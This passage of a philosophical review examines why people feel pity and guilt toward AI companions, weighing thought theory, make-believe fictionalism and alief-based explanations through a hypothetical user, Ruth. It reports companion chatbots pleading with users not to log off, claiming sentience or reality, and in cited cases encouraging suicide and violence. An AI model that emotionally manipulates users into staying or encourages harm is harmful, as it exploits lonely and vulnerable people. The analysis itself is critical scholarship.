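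This is a good defense of the ability to feel emotion at a thought, but it doesn't justify each use of that ability as well. The woman learns from her sinking heart about something her choice could cause. If Ruth stays up because she has imagined the app sitting alone, she may not be sparing anyone any loneliness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls it debatable whether the benefits of emotion for planning and decisions extend to emotions about fiction.

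It also distinguishes an emotion that fits its object from one that is proper to have. Fear fits a battlefield, but it may be the wrong response for a soldier with an important job to do there. Similarly, Ruth's pity may fit the scene the app describes, but she may still have good reason to go to bed.

### When the companion asks its user to stay

Lamarque and Carroll wrote about novels, plays and films, so applying their theory to an AI companion requires an inference. The app's message about lonely evenings makes Ruth think of someone waiting in an empty room. After a year of conversation, she can fill in the details herself, including what they would have talked about. A notice that the app is an AI removes none of these details, so if the thought caused her feeling, the feeling should remain.

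It should also weaken if Ruth turns her attention elsewhere, as the cinema audience does, by thinking about tomorrow's meeting or putting the phone in another room. And it should be weaker from the start if the thought is less vivid. A box that reads "End session?" also gives her the chance to stay, but it gives her almost nothing to imagine.

Unlike a novel, a companion app addresses Ruth directly. Anna Karenina never asks the reader for anything, but the app calls her "you", which makes Ruth the person who is about to leave. The app's loneliness may be imaginary, but she really is logging off, so she can feel guilty as well as sorry.

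Ruth can also act on her guilt. Carroll explains that readers of horror don't flee because they know the monster is fictional. By the same reasoning, knowing the app is artificial should keep Ruth's conduct sensible even while she feels dreadful. But Yanal, whom Moyal-Sharrock quotes, thought that emotions about fiction may be able to motivate us and lack only an opportunity. He might wish to comfort King Lear but has no way to do it, whereas Ruth can type a comforting reply to the app. She can want her guilt to stop without believing anything about the app, and typing may be the quickest way to stop it.

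The other difference is that a companion app gives Ruth new thoughts in response to what she writes, while a film stays the same however she reacts. If she types that she has to be up at six, the app might reply that it will be counting the hours until then, which gives her something new and rather sad to picture. Changing the subject is therefore a less reliable defense in a conversation than in a cinema. Closing the app would stop the replies, though she might still be thinking about the last one when she goes to bed.

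### Predictions of thought theory

If thought theory is right, people who know from the start who or what wrote a message should feel much the same whether the writer was a human or an AI, provided they imagine the same scene equally vividly. That condition makes the theory harder to test, because someone who sees the label "AI" may not bother to picture anyone and may feel less as a result, which would be consistent with the theory. An experimenter would need to measure how vividly people imagined the scene as well as how they felt. If the label weakened their feelings without making the scene less vivid, that would count against thought theory and in favour of the view that emotion depends on belief.

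The two views also differ on which users are most at risk. If pity depends on belief, users who suspect that an AI might have feelings should be the most affected by its pleas. Thought theory predicts that a vivid imagination matters more. A user who is sure that the app feels nothing but cries easily at films should be more vulnerable than an unimaginative user who suspects it might feel something. Long acquaintance and personal details should strengthen the effect in both.

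Disclosure may not be enough to protect children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Paul Harris found that very young children tend to be overcome by fear of a monster under the bed even if they know it isn't real. Older children and adults are generally better at regulating such feelings. If the same is true of AI companions, a young child could understand that the app is a machine and still be unable to use that knowledge to regulate their feelings about it.

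On this view, reminders should help only while they distract the user, so any equally absorbing interruption should work just as well. Some wordings could even backfire. "Your companion does not miss you when you are away" is true if the app has no feelings, but a user can't understand it without thinking of the companion missing them.

The theory explains less about attachment, because it accounts for separate episodes of feeling and not for why someone comes back every night for a year. It does imply that Ruth can take comfort in the thought of a listener without believing she has one, so disclosure shouldn't remove that comfort. It implies very little about persuasion by factual claims, which depends on belief. Ruth can vividly imagine a good night's sleep and still not believe a claim about sleep medication.

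On this view, a manipulative plea should still hurt Ruth even when she knows an AI sent it. Whether she stays will depend partly on how easily she can stop thinking about the plea, so a setting that turns off goodnight messages should protect her better than a notice above them saying they come from an AI.

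## The view that talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton thought that adults at a horror film are playing a game of make-believe, much like a small girl whose father pretends to be a monster. She screams and runs into the next room when he growls and lurches towards her, then comes back and waits for him to do it again. Walton set out this theory in an article, "Fearing Fictions" (1978), and a book, *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), and several philosophers have since applied it to chatbots. If they are right, Ruth may be playing when she tells her companion she is sorry to leave, so she need not be mistaken about what it is.

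### Props and quasi-emotions

Walton uses "make-believe" to mean imagining according to rules. Two children in a wood might agree that every tree stump is a bear. The stumps then determine what the children are supposed to imagine, so a stump hidden behind a bush is a bear in the game even if neither child knows it is there. Walton calls the stumps props and the bear's presence a fictional truth. A novel is also a prop. Tolstoy's text makes it fictional that Anna Karenina leaves her husband, so a reader who imagines her staying with him has got the story wrong.

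Walton's best-known example is Charles, who is watching a film about a terrible green slime. The slime destroys whatever it meets, then fixes its eyes on the camera and heads straight for the audience. Charles shrieks and grips his chair. His muscles are tense, his heart is pounding, and afterwards he says he was terrified.

Walton denies that Charles was afraid of the slime. Charles never thought he was in danger, and he felt no urge to leave the cinema or call the police. Walton calls his pounding heart and the sensations that went with it quasi-fear. Like the film, this quasi-fear is a prop, and together they make it true in the game of make-believe that the slime is threatening Charles and that he is afraid of it. Charles is therefore rather like an actor playing himself. Walton treats pity for Anna Karenina in the same way.

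Many people find this hard to accept, because what Charles feels seems to be plain fear. Walton can agree that it feels the same, but he thinks real fear also pushes people to act. A nervous flyer who boards a plane has to overcome an urge to avoid it, whereas Charles stays in his seat without effort. But this test works better for fear than for other emotions. A widow's grief is real even if it doesn't push her to do anything, since nothing she does will bring her husband back.

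Carroll, the thought theorist, objected that players can usually decide whether to join a game, but a viewer can't simply decide to be unmoved by *The Exorcist*. He also doubted that people could play a game of make-believe without meaning to.

Walton later explained that he meant to deny only that Charles literally fears the slime, not that films cause real emotions. His view of what people feel is therefore close to that of the thought theorists. But he also ties the feeling to an activity with rules and limits, and those limits might protect someone talking to a machine.

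### From novels to chatbots

Paula Sweeney applied the idea to robots in "A Fictional Dualism Model of Social Robots" (2021). On her account, a social robot is a machine with a fictional character laid over it, and people respond emotionally to the character. A woman can talk gently to a robot dog and fuss over its paw without believing it is more than a machine. Sweeney thinks such feelings can make the robot more useful but don't show that it deserves moral consideration.

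A chatbot has no paw, only text, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a puzzle about that text. According to the main philosophical theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate, or follows the conventions of a language, or stands in the right causal relation to the things the words refer to. By these standards a chatbot's output seems to be meaningless, yet people learn things from it. Mallory's solution is that the output is literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful". The text is a prop, and the user imagines that a character has said it. It doesn't matter that nobody meant anything by it, just as an actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the banana farmer had in mind. (Mallory applies this only to the chatbots of his time and allows that later systems might mean what they say.)

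The character is distinct from the software that plays it. The ELIZA program, for example, played a therapist character called DOCTOR. Similarly, Ruth's companion could keep its name and manner after the company replaced the underlying model.

Mallory thinks that Weizenbaum's secretary was playing make-believe too. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life. She might also have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she wanted privacy. He generalises from this case, arguing that either a vast number of people are deluded about chatbots or they are making believe, and that make-believe is the more plausible explanation.

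But some people are unsure what they are talking to, and others may answer a friendly sentence out of habit, without believing or imagining anything.

Many users would also deny that they are pretending. Fictionalists can reply that pretence needn't be deliberate, and *Chatbot apologies* (2025) notes that Mallory's account doesn't require users to pretend self-consciously. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot doesn't feel that she is playing a game, but she is treating Italy as a boot. Pretence may also lie more in what a person does than in what she pictures. For example, a user might type "sleep well" to the app as she would to a flatmate, while thinking about where her toothbrush is.

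If people can make believe without noticing it, the theory is more plausible but also harder to test, because Ruth's denial that she is pretending is no evidence against it. A user who really thought the app slept would type the same words as Ruth, so we could tell the two apart only by how they behave otherwise.

The best evidence that people pretend is what some of them say about themselves. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) collects several such statements. Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, Leo, said "I don't actually believe he's real", but added that his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people read even though they know the stories aren't true. Someone who used a chatbot to imitate a dead man said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him."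 Rosanna Ramos, who turned to chatbots while she was in an abusive relationship, knew that her companion was an AI but sometimes pretended he was real.

These people seem to be describing make-believe, but a few interviews can't show how common it is. Anyone explaining an unusual relationship to a stranger also has a reason to say "I was pretending" rather than something that might sound foolish. Ayrin's remark also suggests that people can easily be affected even while pretending.

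Voinea and colleagues call a chatbot a responsive prop because its text changes with the user. Ayrin decided that Leo would be possessive and protective, and told him about her life and her fantasies. Leo's replies then added details she hadn't supplied, such as that he had two other lovers. The stumps in the wood can also surprise the children, but they don't change in response to how the children react.

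Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, makes a related case in "Talkative AI and the Fiction of Artificial Minds" (2026). According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, he thinks chatbots are a new kind of fictional character because they are interactive, have no author in the traditional sense, and mix the real world with the imaginary one. He uses this to explain why people confide in them and take their advice.

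### Why playing might keep people safe

Fictionalists wrote mainly to explain how people can talk to chatbots without being deluded, but their theory also suggests a way users could be safe. Charles knows the slime isn't real, so he isn't fooled. He can walk out if the film gets too much. Although his heart pounds, he doesn't go home and board up his windows. If Ruth is playing in the same sense, nobody has deceived her, she can stop when she likes, and what she feels during the game doesn't carry over into the rest of her life.

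On this view, users would learn from a notice that the companion is an AI what kind of activity they are starting, as readers do from the words "a novel" on a book's cover. The notice would not correct a false belief, as it would if users' emotions depended on one. Publishers don't repeat "a novel" throughout the book, which suggests that users wouldn't need regular reminders either.

### Whether the user is deceived

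Mallory accepts that some people really are deluded about chatbots, and mentions the controversy over LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, declared conscious in 2022. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin reports that Lemoine sought a lawyer to represent the model's interests, and that Google ended his employment. Shevlin treats this as a fairly clear case of someone sincerely attributing a mind to a chatbot, because people don't usually take such risks for a mind they are only imagining.

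Peters offers a way to judge less dramatic cases. In what Peters calls imaginative affirmation, a user treats the chatbot as having feelings in her imagination because this makes the conversation more enjoyable. She may believe that it has none. Her attitude isn't a belief because she doesn't rely on it when she makes plans.

Suppose a friend invites Ruth to spend the weekend in a cottage with no phone signal. If she tells her chatbot that she'll miss it and goes anyway, she may well be playing. But if she turns the invitation down because the chatbot would be alone all weekend, she is treating its loneliness as a reason to change her plans, and it would be odd to call that a game. Plenty of users are probably somewhere in between, like a woman who goes to the cottage but feels she should have given the chatbot more warning.

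A user can also treat the character as fiction while taking seriously what lies behind it. When an actor playing Hamlet shouts at his mother, the audience knows that Hamlet is fictional but the actor is real, and the actor's intentions explain the shouting. Shevlin argues that the comparison with role-play doesn't explain what corresponds to the actor in a chatbot. A modern chatbot keeps up a consistent personality, takes in new information and works with other systems, which is hard to explain if no agent is playing the role. He suggests that language models may have beliefs and desires of a minimal kind.

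Whether or not he is right about that, users can fill the gap themselves. Ruth might know that her companion's childhood by the sea is made up and still think that an AI enjoys making it up for her.

Telling her that she is talking to an AI wouldn't correct this, because the companion may also be an AI within the story. In the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one man said of his companion, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself", but he still felt that she existed. New York's notice that he was not communicating with a human would not contradict their shared story. According to Voinea and colleagues, Character.AI goes further by warning users, in the box where they type, that "everything Characters say is made up". This warning is about the story itself, so it is harder to make part of the story.

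Companion chatbots sometimes insist that they are real, as many participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reported. One told its user that its existence was "simply the truth" and did not require her belief. Fiction has always done this to some extent. *Robinson Crusoe* presents itself as a true history, and the film *Fargo* opens with a statement that its events really happened, which Mallory observes a viewer might believe. But a reader who is unsure about *Robinson Crusoe* can check whether it is shelved as fiction, while a user whose companion says it loves her has to work out for herself whether that is part of the make-believe.

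### Whether the user can stop playing

Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction because they lack the clear boundaries of games and novels. A child can end a game by saying that she isn't playing any more, and a novel has chapter breaks and an ending, but a chatbot is available at any hour and appears in a window much like the one people use to message their friends. They suspect that companies make the fiction leaky on purpose to keep users engaged. For example, a companion that remembers earlier conversations and says "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" is talking like an ordinary friend. The researchers think that most users can probably still keep the fiction separate from their lives, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles may find this harder.

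Shevlin thinks the difficulty is more general. He argues that people easily keep an ironic distance from a novel or a video game, but firms often design companions to erode that distance, with emotive language and features that build a relationship. To go on treating such a companion as a role, users have to keep suppressing the social reactions that its makers want from them, a stance he calls "psychologically unstable". People can become attached even to general assistants. Shevlin mentions Rob Burley, a television producer who wrote about his intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that claimed to be sentient and asked him to recognise the possibility. Such claims presumably make it harder for a user to keep treating the conversation as make-believe.

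This argument is based on design, so it doesn't establish how quickly irony wears off, or whether it does in most people. Soap opera actors play the same part for decades without coming to believe in it, and tabletop role-players may speak as wizards every week for years. But role-players see each other drop their roles during breaks, which reminds them that they are playing a game. Ruth plays alone with a companion that may never break character. To find out whether this kind of irony fades, researchers would have to follow users like her for months and ask both whether they believe the companion has feelings and whether they have begun to plan around them.

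Roberts, however, argues that fictionalism explains why people have few qualms about rebooting a chatbot, wiping its memory or switching it off, and why they don't worry that it is bored or lonely between conversations, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. In his view, they enjoy the character's company while knowing that "little is at stake, morally speaking". If that is true of most companion users, they can stop playing the game without feeling guilty.

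However, this is a general impression of how people treat chatbots, and it may fit someone who asks for recipes better than it fits Ruth. It also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a theory of make-believe. People switch off a radio in the middle of a play without qualms because they think the radio feels nothing, and they may think the same of a chatbot.

People can find it hard to stop talking to a chatbot even if they don't feel guilty about leaving it. Some users have grieved when a company only changed their companion. The make-believe view can explain why users needn't feel guilty towards the character, but it gives no reason to think they won't miss it.

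### Whether the feeling stays inside the game

The slime doesn't know Charles's name. It seems to head for him only because it heads for the camera, and it would do the same if the cinema were empty. Nothing it does gives him a reason to change his plans for the following week.

Suppose Ruth's manager offers her a promotion that would mean working late. She tells her chatbot companion, which has a record of her name, her salary and how her last argument with the manager ended. It replies that the manager has never valued her and that she would have no evenings to herself. The friend giving this advice is fictional, but if Ruth turns the promotion down, she will earn less in real life.

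Fictionalists can't easily deny that this happens, because they need something like it to explain how people learn from chatbots. When someone reports that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, says a film starts at eight, it is only make-believe that Siri has said anything, but the person really expects the film to start at eight. Mallory calls this exporting a claim from the game into daily life. *Chatbot apologies* calls such make-believe "world-oriented" and compares it to a woman telling her son to look just below Orion's belt. She doesn't believe in a giant hunter, but she wants him to look at a real patch of sky.

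Whether it is safe to export a claim from the game depends on its source. Mallory compares chatbots to pocket calculators. People treat calculators as if they answered questions, and can trust them because the answers reliably match the correct sums. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that this misses the difference between advanced chatbots and very simple machines, since on Mallory's account a chatbot is merely a more effective prop. The objection is about whether chatbots can make assertions, but the difference also matters for Ruth, because a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can bring up her manager.

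Roberts, too, expects characters of this kind to influence what people think about the world. A chatbot can follow the news and the opinion polls and offer views on them from one day to the next. Neuroscience News quotes his warning that such characters may seem friendly and convincing even when they are unreliable, and may persuade people of things that are "false, unjustified, or unethical". (Readers can also pick up false beliefs from ordinary novels, so this isn't peculiar to chatbots.)

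Comfort can pass from the make-believe into real life without depending on any claim. The man whose companion knew that she was virtual used to send her photos of the terrible meals he got at work. She wrote back that she wished she could cook for him, and he told the interviewers that he felt "deeply, deeply moved". Walton's theory fits part of this. If he pitied her because she could never come and cook, that was quasi-pity, since her wish belonged to the story. But the bad meals were real, and so, presumably, was his wish that somebody would care about them. Unlike Charles's fear, which is about a danger that exists only in the film, this man's comfort was about his own life.

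*Chatbot apologies* argues that anyone who doubts that make-believe can explain a chatbot's factual statements should doubt even more that it can explain the chatbot's apologies. Ruth can check a film time against a timetable, but if the app tells her it is sorry for upsetting her, she has nothing to check the apology against, and all she can take from the game is how it made her feel.

If Ruth answers her companion's plea with a few kind words, she is making a move in the game, much as the little girl does when she runs away. But replying still takes up real time at the end of her evening. So even if quasi-guilt never pushes anyone to act outside a game, Ruth can lose an hour of sleep because of what it leads her to do within one.

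Voinea and colleagues accept the fictionalist account but still think companions can do serious harm. Their article opens with two people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and a man who tried to reach Queen Elizabeth II to kill her, encouraged by his AI companion. People dispute how far the companies are to blame for cases like these. The researchers argue that a company is morally responsible for harm it could reasonably foresee and prevent. Unlike a novelist, who can't rewrite a book readers already have, a company can watch for dangerous conversations and change how its chatbot replies. It can foresee that some users will depend on the chatbot too heavily without predicting exactly what the chatbot will say to any one person.

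Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, conclude that fictionalism offers insights but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns. Critics of chatbots that imitate empathy fear that users will become emotionally dependent, lose some of their autonomy, be exploited or become deluded. If every user were playing make-believe, nobody would be deluded, but the other dangers would remain, just as people who know that a slot machine is a game can still be unable to stop playing it.

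### What make-believe predicts

Like thought theory, this view predicts that an AI companion can strongly move people who have always known it is an AI. The two theories differ more in what they predict about behavior. If users are playing make-believe, their feelings should influence what they do outside the conversation much less than what they type during it.

But conduct isn't always easy to interpret. Ruth could lose sleep over her companion and still be playing, just as people stay up until two in the morning to finish a novel because they enjoy it. A better test is whether users will give something up for the companion's sake and get nothing back. For example, a company might offer to keep a woman's companion running for three dollars a month after she moves to a new app, although she could never talk to it again. She might gladly pay if she cared about it the way people care about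 a dog they have to leave behind, but if she was only playing, she would have no reason to, because the game would be over.

On this view, attachment should survive disclosure, since people return to games they enjoy even though they know the games are make-believe. Bad writing by the chatbot should weaken attachment more than disclosure does. If a companion chatbot forgot the name of a user's sister or gave the same reply three nights in a row, it would be a worse prop in the game, and the user should lose interest faster than she would after reading repeated notices that it is artificial.

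On this view, a reminder should interrupt the game only if it comes from outside the story. Telling users that the character and everything it says are invented should therefore work better than telling them it is an AI, at least when the character is also an AI in the story. If the companion gives the reminder itself, perhaps adding that it wishes it were human, the reminder should not interrupt the game and may even make the story more touching.

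Knowing that the companion is a character should stop users from believing what it says about its own life, such as that it went for a walk this morning. This knowledge should protect them much less from what the companion says about their lives. A reminder that the companion is a character might not make the remark about Ruth's manager any less persuasive.

If a user is playing make-believe, a chatbot's plea at bedtime should often get her to write a few more lines, since comforting the character is part of the game, but it shouldn't get her to cancel a weekend with friends. This protection lasts only while she treats the conversation as a game. If Shevlin is right that companion chatbots gradually weaken users' ironic detachment, the same plea should affect Ruth more after a year than in her first week, even if she would have said both times that the app was only a machine.

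## The view that social responses are automatic

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people respond automatically to social cues, such as a question or a cry of pain, whatever they believe about the source. If they are right, Ruth may feel a pang at her companion's goodnight message before she has formed a belief about it, imagined anyone waiting, or started playing a game. She could read and fully understand a notice that the app is an AI and still feel the same pang at the next message.

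### Alief

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, thousands of feet above the bottom. Nobody would step onto it if they thought it might break. Yet she quotes a newspaper report of a visitor who clutched the side with one hand and a security guard with the other, and didn't dare approach the transparent centre.

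In Gendler's account, the visitor believes the floor is safe but "alieves" that it isn't. An alief is an automatic, habitual response with three linked parts: a way of representing the situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, the visitor sees what looks like a cliff edge, feels afraid and tenses to retreat. The sight of the drop sets off all three, whatever the visitor believes about the floor's safety.

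An alief differs from a weak belief. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a glass bridge. She would cross, as sure the bridge would hold as if the drop were only five feet, but she would still shudder. The philosopher H. H. Price described a man who avoids walking under ladders unless he is about to miss a train. Price called this attitude a half-belief. It disappears when something important is at stake, whereas the fear on the bridge remains.

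Gendler uses an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin to show that alief also differs from imagining. People watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison", a label that also had a skull and crossbones on it. They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle. They believed the bottle contained sugar, and if they imagined what its label described, they imagined a bottle without cyanide. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off an alief anyway.

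Thought theorists could explain this too, since it is hard to understand "not poison" without thinking of poison. But Gendler also holds that a cue can set off an alief without the person being aware of it, which thought theorists would find harder to accept.

Her evidence for unconscious aliefs is less secure. It comes largely from priming experiments, in which a few words hidden in a puzzle seemed to change how people behaved. In the best-known experiment, John Bargh and colleagues found that people walked to the lift more slowly after a puzzle containing words such as "bingo" and "wrinkle". When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing, the words made no difference. The glass walkway is a better example because the visitor's fear is obvious to her and everyone else.

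Another philosopher, Andy Egan, worried that an alief might really be three states: having something in mind, feeling something and getting ready to act. Gendler replied that needing three terms to describe a state doesn't make it three states. A baby's sense of its mother, its feeling of comfort and the pursing of its lips to drink may all belong to one primitive response, from which belief and desire later develop. Her reply shows only that alief could be a single state. She also allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a readiness to act, which makes it harder to say what would count as evidence against her. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real category but argues that it explains less than Gendler claims.

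If the parts are separate, Ruth might stop feeling guilty about closing the app but still type one more reply out of habit.

### The polite computer users

You will probably give a kinder opinion of a soup to the cook who made it than to a stranger at the next table. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and their colleagues tested whether people follow social rules like this one with machines. They took findings about how people treat each other and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Their research became known as "computers are social actors".

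In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe an experiment on politeness toward computers. Twenty-two experienced computer users learned twenty facts about Americans, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer then gave them a test, marked it, and told every participant that it had done a great job as a tutor. Half of the participants rated the tutor on the same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a computer across the room.

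Participants who used the same computer gave it better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite. When the researchers explained what they had predicted, all the participants said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

The researchers found the same pattern when they compared people who rated the tutor on its own screen with people who used pencil and paper. They also gave the computers recorded human voices, but this made people no more polite than text had.

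In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) attribute such behaviour to mindlessness. A question like "How did this computer do?" sets off a familiar social routine, and people follow it without checking whether it suits the situation. Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people didn't need a separate response to machines. They think people can override the social response with effort, but that doing so is hard to keep up and less likely when people are tired or busy.

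Reeves and Nass also rejected several other explanations. The participants used computers every day, and many wrote programs, so they were unlikely to think the machine had feelings. They weren't being polite to the programmer either, because those who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. Reeves and Nass ruled out make-believe because nobody reported pretending. But fictionalists say people can pretend without noticing, and Reeves and Nass can hardly rely on what participants said about pretending when they reject what participants said about being polite.

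A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no human tutor, so it can show that people followed a social rule with a computer, but not whether they followed it as strongly as they would have with a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people did more to manage the impression they made on an interviewer labelled as human than on one labelled as a computer. Beliefs about the other party can therefore change social behaviour, even if some of the response is automatic.

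### Whether people are still polite to computers

Evelien Heyselaar, a communication researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people. The replication, published in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), closely followed the original script, including the computer's praise of itself. The original participants gave an average rating of 5.6 when answering on the tutor's own computer and 4.5 when answering on a different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7, and the answers varied about as much on each computer.

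Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day mostly wrote documents and emails on them, so a computer that taught them and commented on its own teaching was unusual. Other researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. Heyselaar argues that the technologies that drew social responses were the newer ones, but this is difficult to test after the fact. Few people in 2003 had much experience of chatbots, so the 2003 chatbot could easily be considered new as well.

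At least two other explanations are possible. The original experiment had only about ten people in each group, so its large effect may have been partly luck. Heyselaar also points out that people now tend to assume computers are connected, so participants may have thought the tutor could see what they typed next door and been polite on both machines. The ratings are consistent with this, because they hardly changed between the two studies on the tutor's own computer but rose on the other one. But the studies took place in different countries almost thirty years apart, so comparing their raw scores provides only weak evidence.

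If the novelty explanation is right, it seriously undermines Reeves and Nass's claims that everyone responds this way and that experience doesn't change it. It is much less of a problem for Gendler, who thinks aliefs depend partly on a person's experience. Decades of using computers as tools could have taught people to stop being polite to them. Similarly, a year of talking to a companion that asks about her day could teach Ruth to respond to it more as she would to a friend.

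Researchers still apply the idea to language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a useful starting point for thinking about etiquette, and cites a finding that impolite prompts tend to make models perform worse. That finding is about the models' behavior, so it doesn't test whether people respond to them automatically. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which measures the energy chatbots use to answer a thank-you, notes that users still address them politely. They may do so automatically, but some may be polite on purpose because they think it gets them better answers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could repeat the tutoring experiment with a language model and see whether people rate it more kindly when they give the rating to the model itself.

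### The virtual woman who asked to stop

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, but the participants didn't know this. In one version, 65% continued to the highest voltage despite the man's screams.

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) repeated Milgram's procedure in virtual reality with 34 people. All of them knew that neither the shocks nor the woman receiving them was real. Twenty-three saw and heard a life-sized animated woman behind a partition. She flinched at the shocks, complained that she had never agreed to this, and near the end slumped forward and stopped responding. The other eleven saw her only during a brief introduction and then read her answers as text.

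All eleven people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 who could see her stopped early, although three of these missed only the final shock. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one person in the text group. (Five of those twelve knew Milgram's study well, which may have influenced them.)

The researchers also measured heart rate and how well the skin conducted electricity, which increases when a person is aroused. Skin conductance was higher in people who could see the woman, especially during the later shocks, when she was most distressed. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 early in the session and 78 by the end. The text group's average rose from 78 to 82 and then fell to 79.

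Near the end, the woman did not answer a question, which counted as wrong under the rules. People who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again, apparently to give her another chance. Two others admitted they had stressed the correct answers earlier to help her. It makes no sense to treat an animation this way, and the response goes further than a cinema audience's fear because the participants acted on what they felt.

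But the results don't show that text is safe. The woman never protested by text, so the two groups differed in what she said as well as in whether they could see her. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. An AI companion protests in writing when it asks its user not to leave.

The responses also may not have been automatic. Some participants said that their discomfort came from wondering "what if it were real?", which seems to fit thought theory better. Others said they could continue only because they kept reassuring themselves that nothing was happening. Their knowledge helped them act against their feelings, though it didn't keep them calm. Ruth might likewise find it easier to close the app if she reminds herself that nobody is there, even if she still feels bad.

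### From a brief reaction to a lasting bond

The politeness experiment and the virtual Milgram study each measured reactions within a single session. Attachment lasts much longer, and it includes missing the companion between conversations. Users have also grieved when a company altered their particular companion. If Ruth's warmth were only a reflex triggered by friendly sentences, any friendly chatbot should satisfy her.

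Gendler's theory can explain more of this, because aliefs can be learned. If Ruth has talked to the app after dinner for a year, sitting down on the sofa may be enough to make her expect comfort and reach for her phone. A different chatbot wouldn't fit the pattern as well, since it would have another name and greet her differently. This could explain the habit and part of the distress when the companion changes. It less easily explains why she hopes the app will be proud of her, or why she decides to tell it something she has kept from her sister. Both seem to require thoughts about who the companion is.

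Repeated contact doesn't always strengthen a bond. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and repeatedly rated their relationship with it. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation. Current AI companions remember more and converse much better, so they may hold people's interest for longer. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that many small social reactions add up to an attachment.

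### Changing the response through practice or design

Gendler thinks people can change an alief through practice, but not simply by deciding to. A guard who crosses the glass walkway every day will probably stop trembling, even though his beliefs haven't changed. People can also train themselves this way deliberately. Ruth might close the app at a set bedtime every night, whatever it has just written, until leaving no longer feels rude. Practice can also work against her, since each night she stays after a plea makes staying more of a habit.

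Ruth could also avoid the cue. Gendler suspects that she would have to close her eyes to cross a glass bridge, which would hide the drop without changing her beliefs. Ruth can do something similar by turning off notifications, but she can't easily stop the app from pleading during a conversation, though the company that makes it can.

Luria (2025), a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that companies should make chatbots less human-like because most users already know they aren't talking to a person. Luria objects to chatbots that seem to pause for thought, exclaim "Ouch!" or mention children they don't have. A companion chatbot could support someone who is upset without claiming to have felt the same way. Because the article is an argument rather than an experiment, it does not show which of these features matter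 or how much users would lose without them.

The politeness experiments give mixed guidance on how to design a companion. The tutoring computer called itself "this computer", never said "I" and never mentioned feelings. If the original result was sound, people were polite to it anyway, so removing "I" and talk of feelings from a companion might do little to reduce social responses. A more robotic voice might not help much either, since adding a human voice had made no difference. If Heyselaar's result is more reliable, plain wording may be enough to stop people treating a machine socially, at least once they are used to it. But no tutor in either experiment asked people not to leave, so removing such pleas from a companion seems safer than having it make them in a flatter voice.

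### Predictions of the automatic view

If social responses are automatic, people should have much the same first reaction to a message whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. A difference may appear once they have had time to think about the source. That difference should be smaller when they are tired or distracted, so knowing that she is talking to an AI would protect Ruth less if she is tired at eleven at night.

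Researchers could also use distraction to tell this view apart from thought theory. They could ask people to hold a seven-digit number in mind while reading an AI companion's plea. According to thought theory, the distracted people should feel less, because they have less attention to spare for picturing anyone. If the response is automatic, they should feel about as much as usual and find the plea harder to resist.

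If social responses are automatic, questionnaires should underestimate the effect. The people in the tutoring experiment were sure they hadn't been polite. Similarly, Ruth might sincerely report that the goodnight messages don't bother her but take longer to log off on nights when she gets one. Researchers would have to time how long she takes to log off as well as ask her about the messages.

On this view, reminders should help only while users are thinking about them, and a user who has seen the same notice a hundred times may no longer think about it. Attachment should depend more on how often people use a companion and how it talks to them than on what they believe it is. Versions of the view differ on whether social responses last. Reeves and Nass would expect people to keep responding socially for as long as the cues last, while the novelty explanation implies that the responses will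 fade.

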